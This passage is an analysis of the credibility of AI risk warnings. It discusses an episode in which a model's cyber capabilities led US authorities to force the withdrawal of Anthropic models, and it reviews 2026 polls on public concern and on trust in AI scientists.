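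In June the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's alarm was therefore partly justified and partly unproven. Epoch looked at what the model could do, much as programmers tested for the millennium bug by setting a computer's clock forward. This approach is useful because an absence of attacks would not have shown whether the limits had worked or the model had been harmless.

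On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls, which govern who abroad may obtain a technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice.

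The order of events doesn't establish that Anthropic frightened the government into banning its products. In April, Anthropic limited access to the model, citing its hacking ability. By June it had decided that safeguards made a general release acceptable, so the department was overruling the company rather than taking its advice. The use of export controls suggests a concern about foreign users, though the department may have chosen that legal tool for other reasons. Politics may also have mattered, since Anthropic had recently clashed with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, over military uses of its models.

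Fault is hard to assign because the government's reasoning is much less clear than the prediction, which is public and has been checked by an outside group. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangements. If people see the withdrawal as an overreaction, they may blame Anthropic's warning for a decision the company didn't make.

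The episode burdened the general public far less than school closures did, since customers lost only two products for 19 days. If people mainly resent heavy burdens that turn out to be unnecessary, AI warnings have not yet faced the hardest test of their credibility.

### Public concern in 2026

Coxon's warning attracted more attention than earlier ones, the opposite of what would be expected if those had damaged the credibility of new warnings. His post passed 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. Politicians from both US parties responded to Coxon's post. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the Democratic-aligned senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

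People can read a warning without believing it, however. Lichtenberg suggests that the post spread partly because the public had already turned against the data centres that run AI, over issues such as electricity bills. He also cites the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show that Coxon was more credible than Leike.

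Polls are better evidence, and they show widespread concern. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

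The concern isn't new, and it appears across differently worded polls. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already reported worsening views and low trust in AI in March. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans had cooled towards AI after two years of improving attitudes. In November the research website Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, and found this to be true in all five.

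Hendershott and Jones are therefore wrong if they mean that most people have stopped taking AI risk seriously. A weaker version of their claim could still be true, because people may believe a warning without doing much about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. About 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, the share was roughly 7%, almost the same as among everyone else. Either they didn't mean "likely", or they saw no point in voting on it. Opinion may have hardened since, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

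Warnings can still persuade people who haven't heard them before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard in March about a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. Among 89 attendees who answered surveys before and after, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered them. The attendees chose to come and were already unusually worried, so the result is weak evidence about the public. It does suggest that people who have heard the arguments many times are harder to persuade, which could be due to fatigue or to their having already made up their minds.

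### Trust in AI researchers

People can worry about AI without trusting those who warn about it. Someone may fear AI because researchers say it is dangerous, or because they think those researchers are reckless. In the second case, each new warning from an AI company could both raise concern and lower trust. The Quinnipiac pollsters also found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, and people can worry about such misuse without trusting extinction forecasts.

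In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) measured trust directly by asking national samples of US adults to rate scientists on a scale from 1 to 5. They surveyed about 1,600 people in February 2024 and 1,700 a year later. They had asked a similar sample about climate scientists in November 2023.

| Average rating out of 5 | AI scientists, 2024 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
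|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

People trusted AI scientists less than other scientists, but there is no sign that trust in them fell over that year. The gap was more than twice as large for trustworthiness as for competence, which fits suspicion about motives better than disappointment with failed forecasts. The marketing charge may therefore describe a real weakness, even if it is unfair to people like Coxon. Climate scientists scored about as well as scientists in general despite dozens of failed predictions of climate catastrophe, which counts against Hendershott's claim that climate warnings had used up the public's trust.

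The survey is limited because its term "AI scientists" covers both people who build AI and people who warn about it, and some people do both. It also took place well before Coxon's resignation and the Mythos affair, so it can't show their effects.

Americans seem to trust some AI experts more than others. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits, though one person in five trusted nobody. Technology companies came fourth among the groups that people thought should decide how advanced AI develops. The institute organised the pause letter and has an interest in the result, but the pattern is plausible. It suggests that people would be less suspicious of a warning from a university than of the same warning from a company about to sell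 shares.

Politics could quickly change how much the public trusts AI researchers. In the surveys by Walter and colleagues, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and also found AI was not a polarised issue, although supporters of the two parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. On 14 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned, Trump told a technology conference by phone that fears about AI were a "sick conspiracy". If Republican voters follow him rather than Cruz, trust in AI researchers could split along party lines, as trust in climate scientists has, before any of their dated forecasts can be checked.
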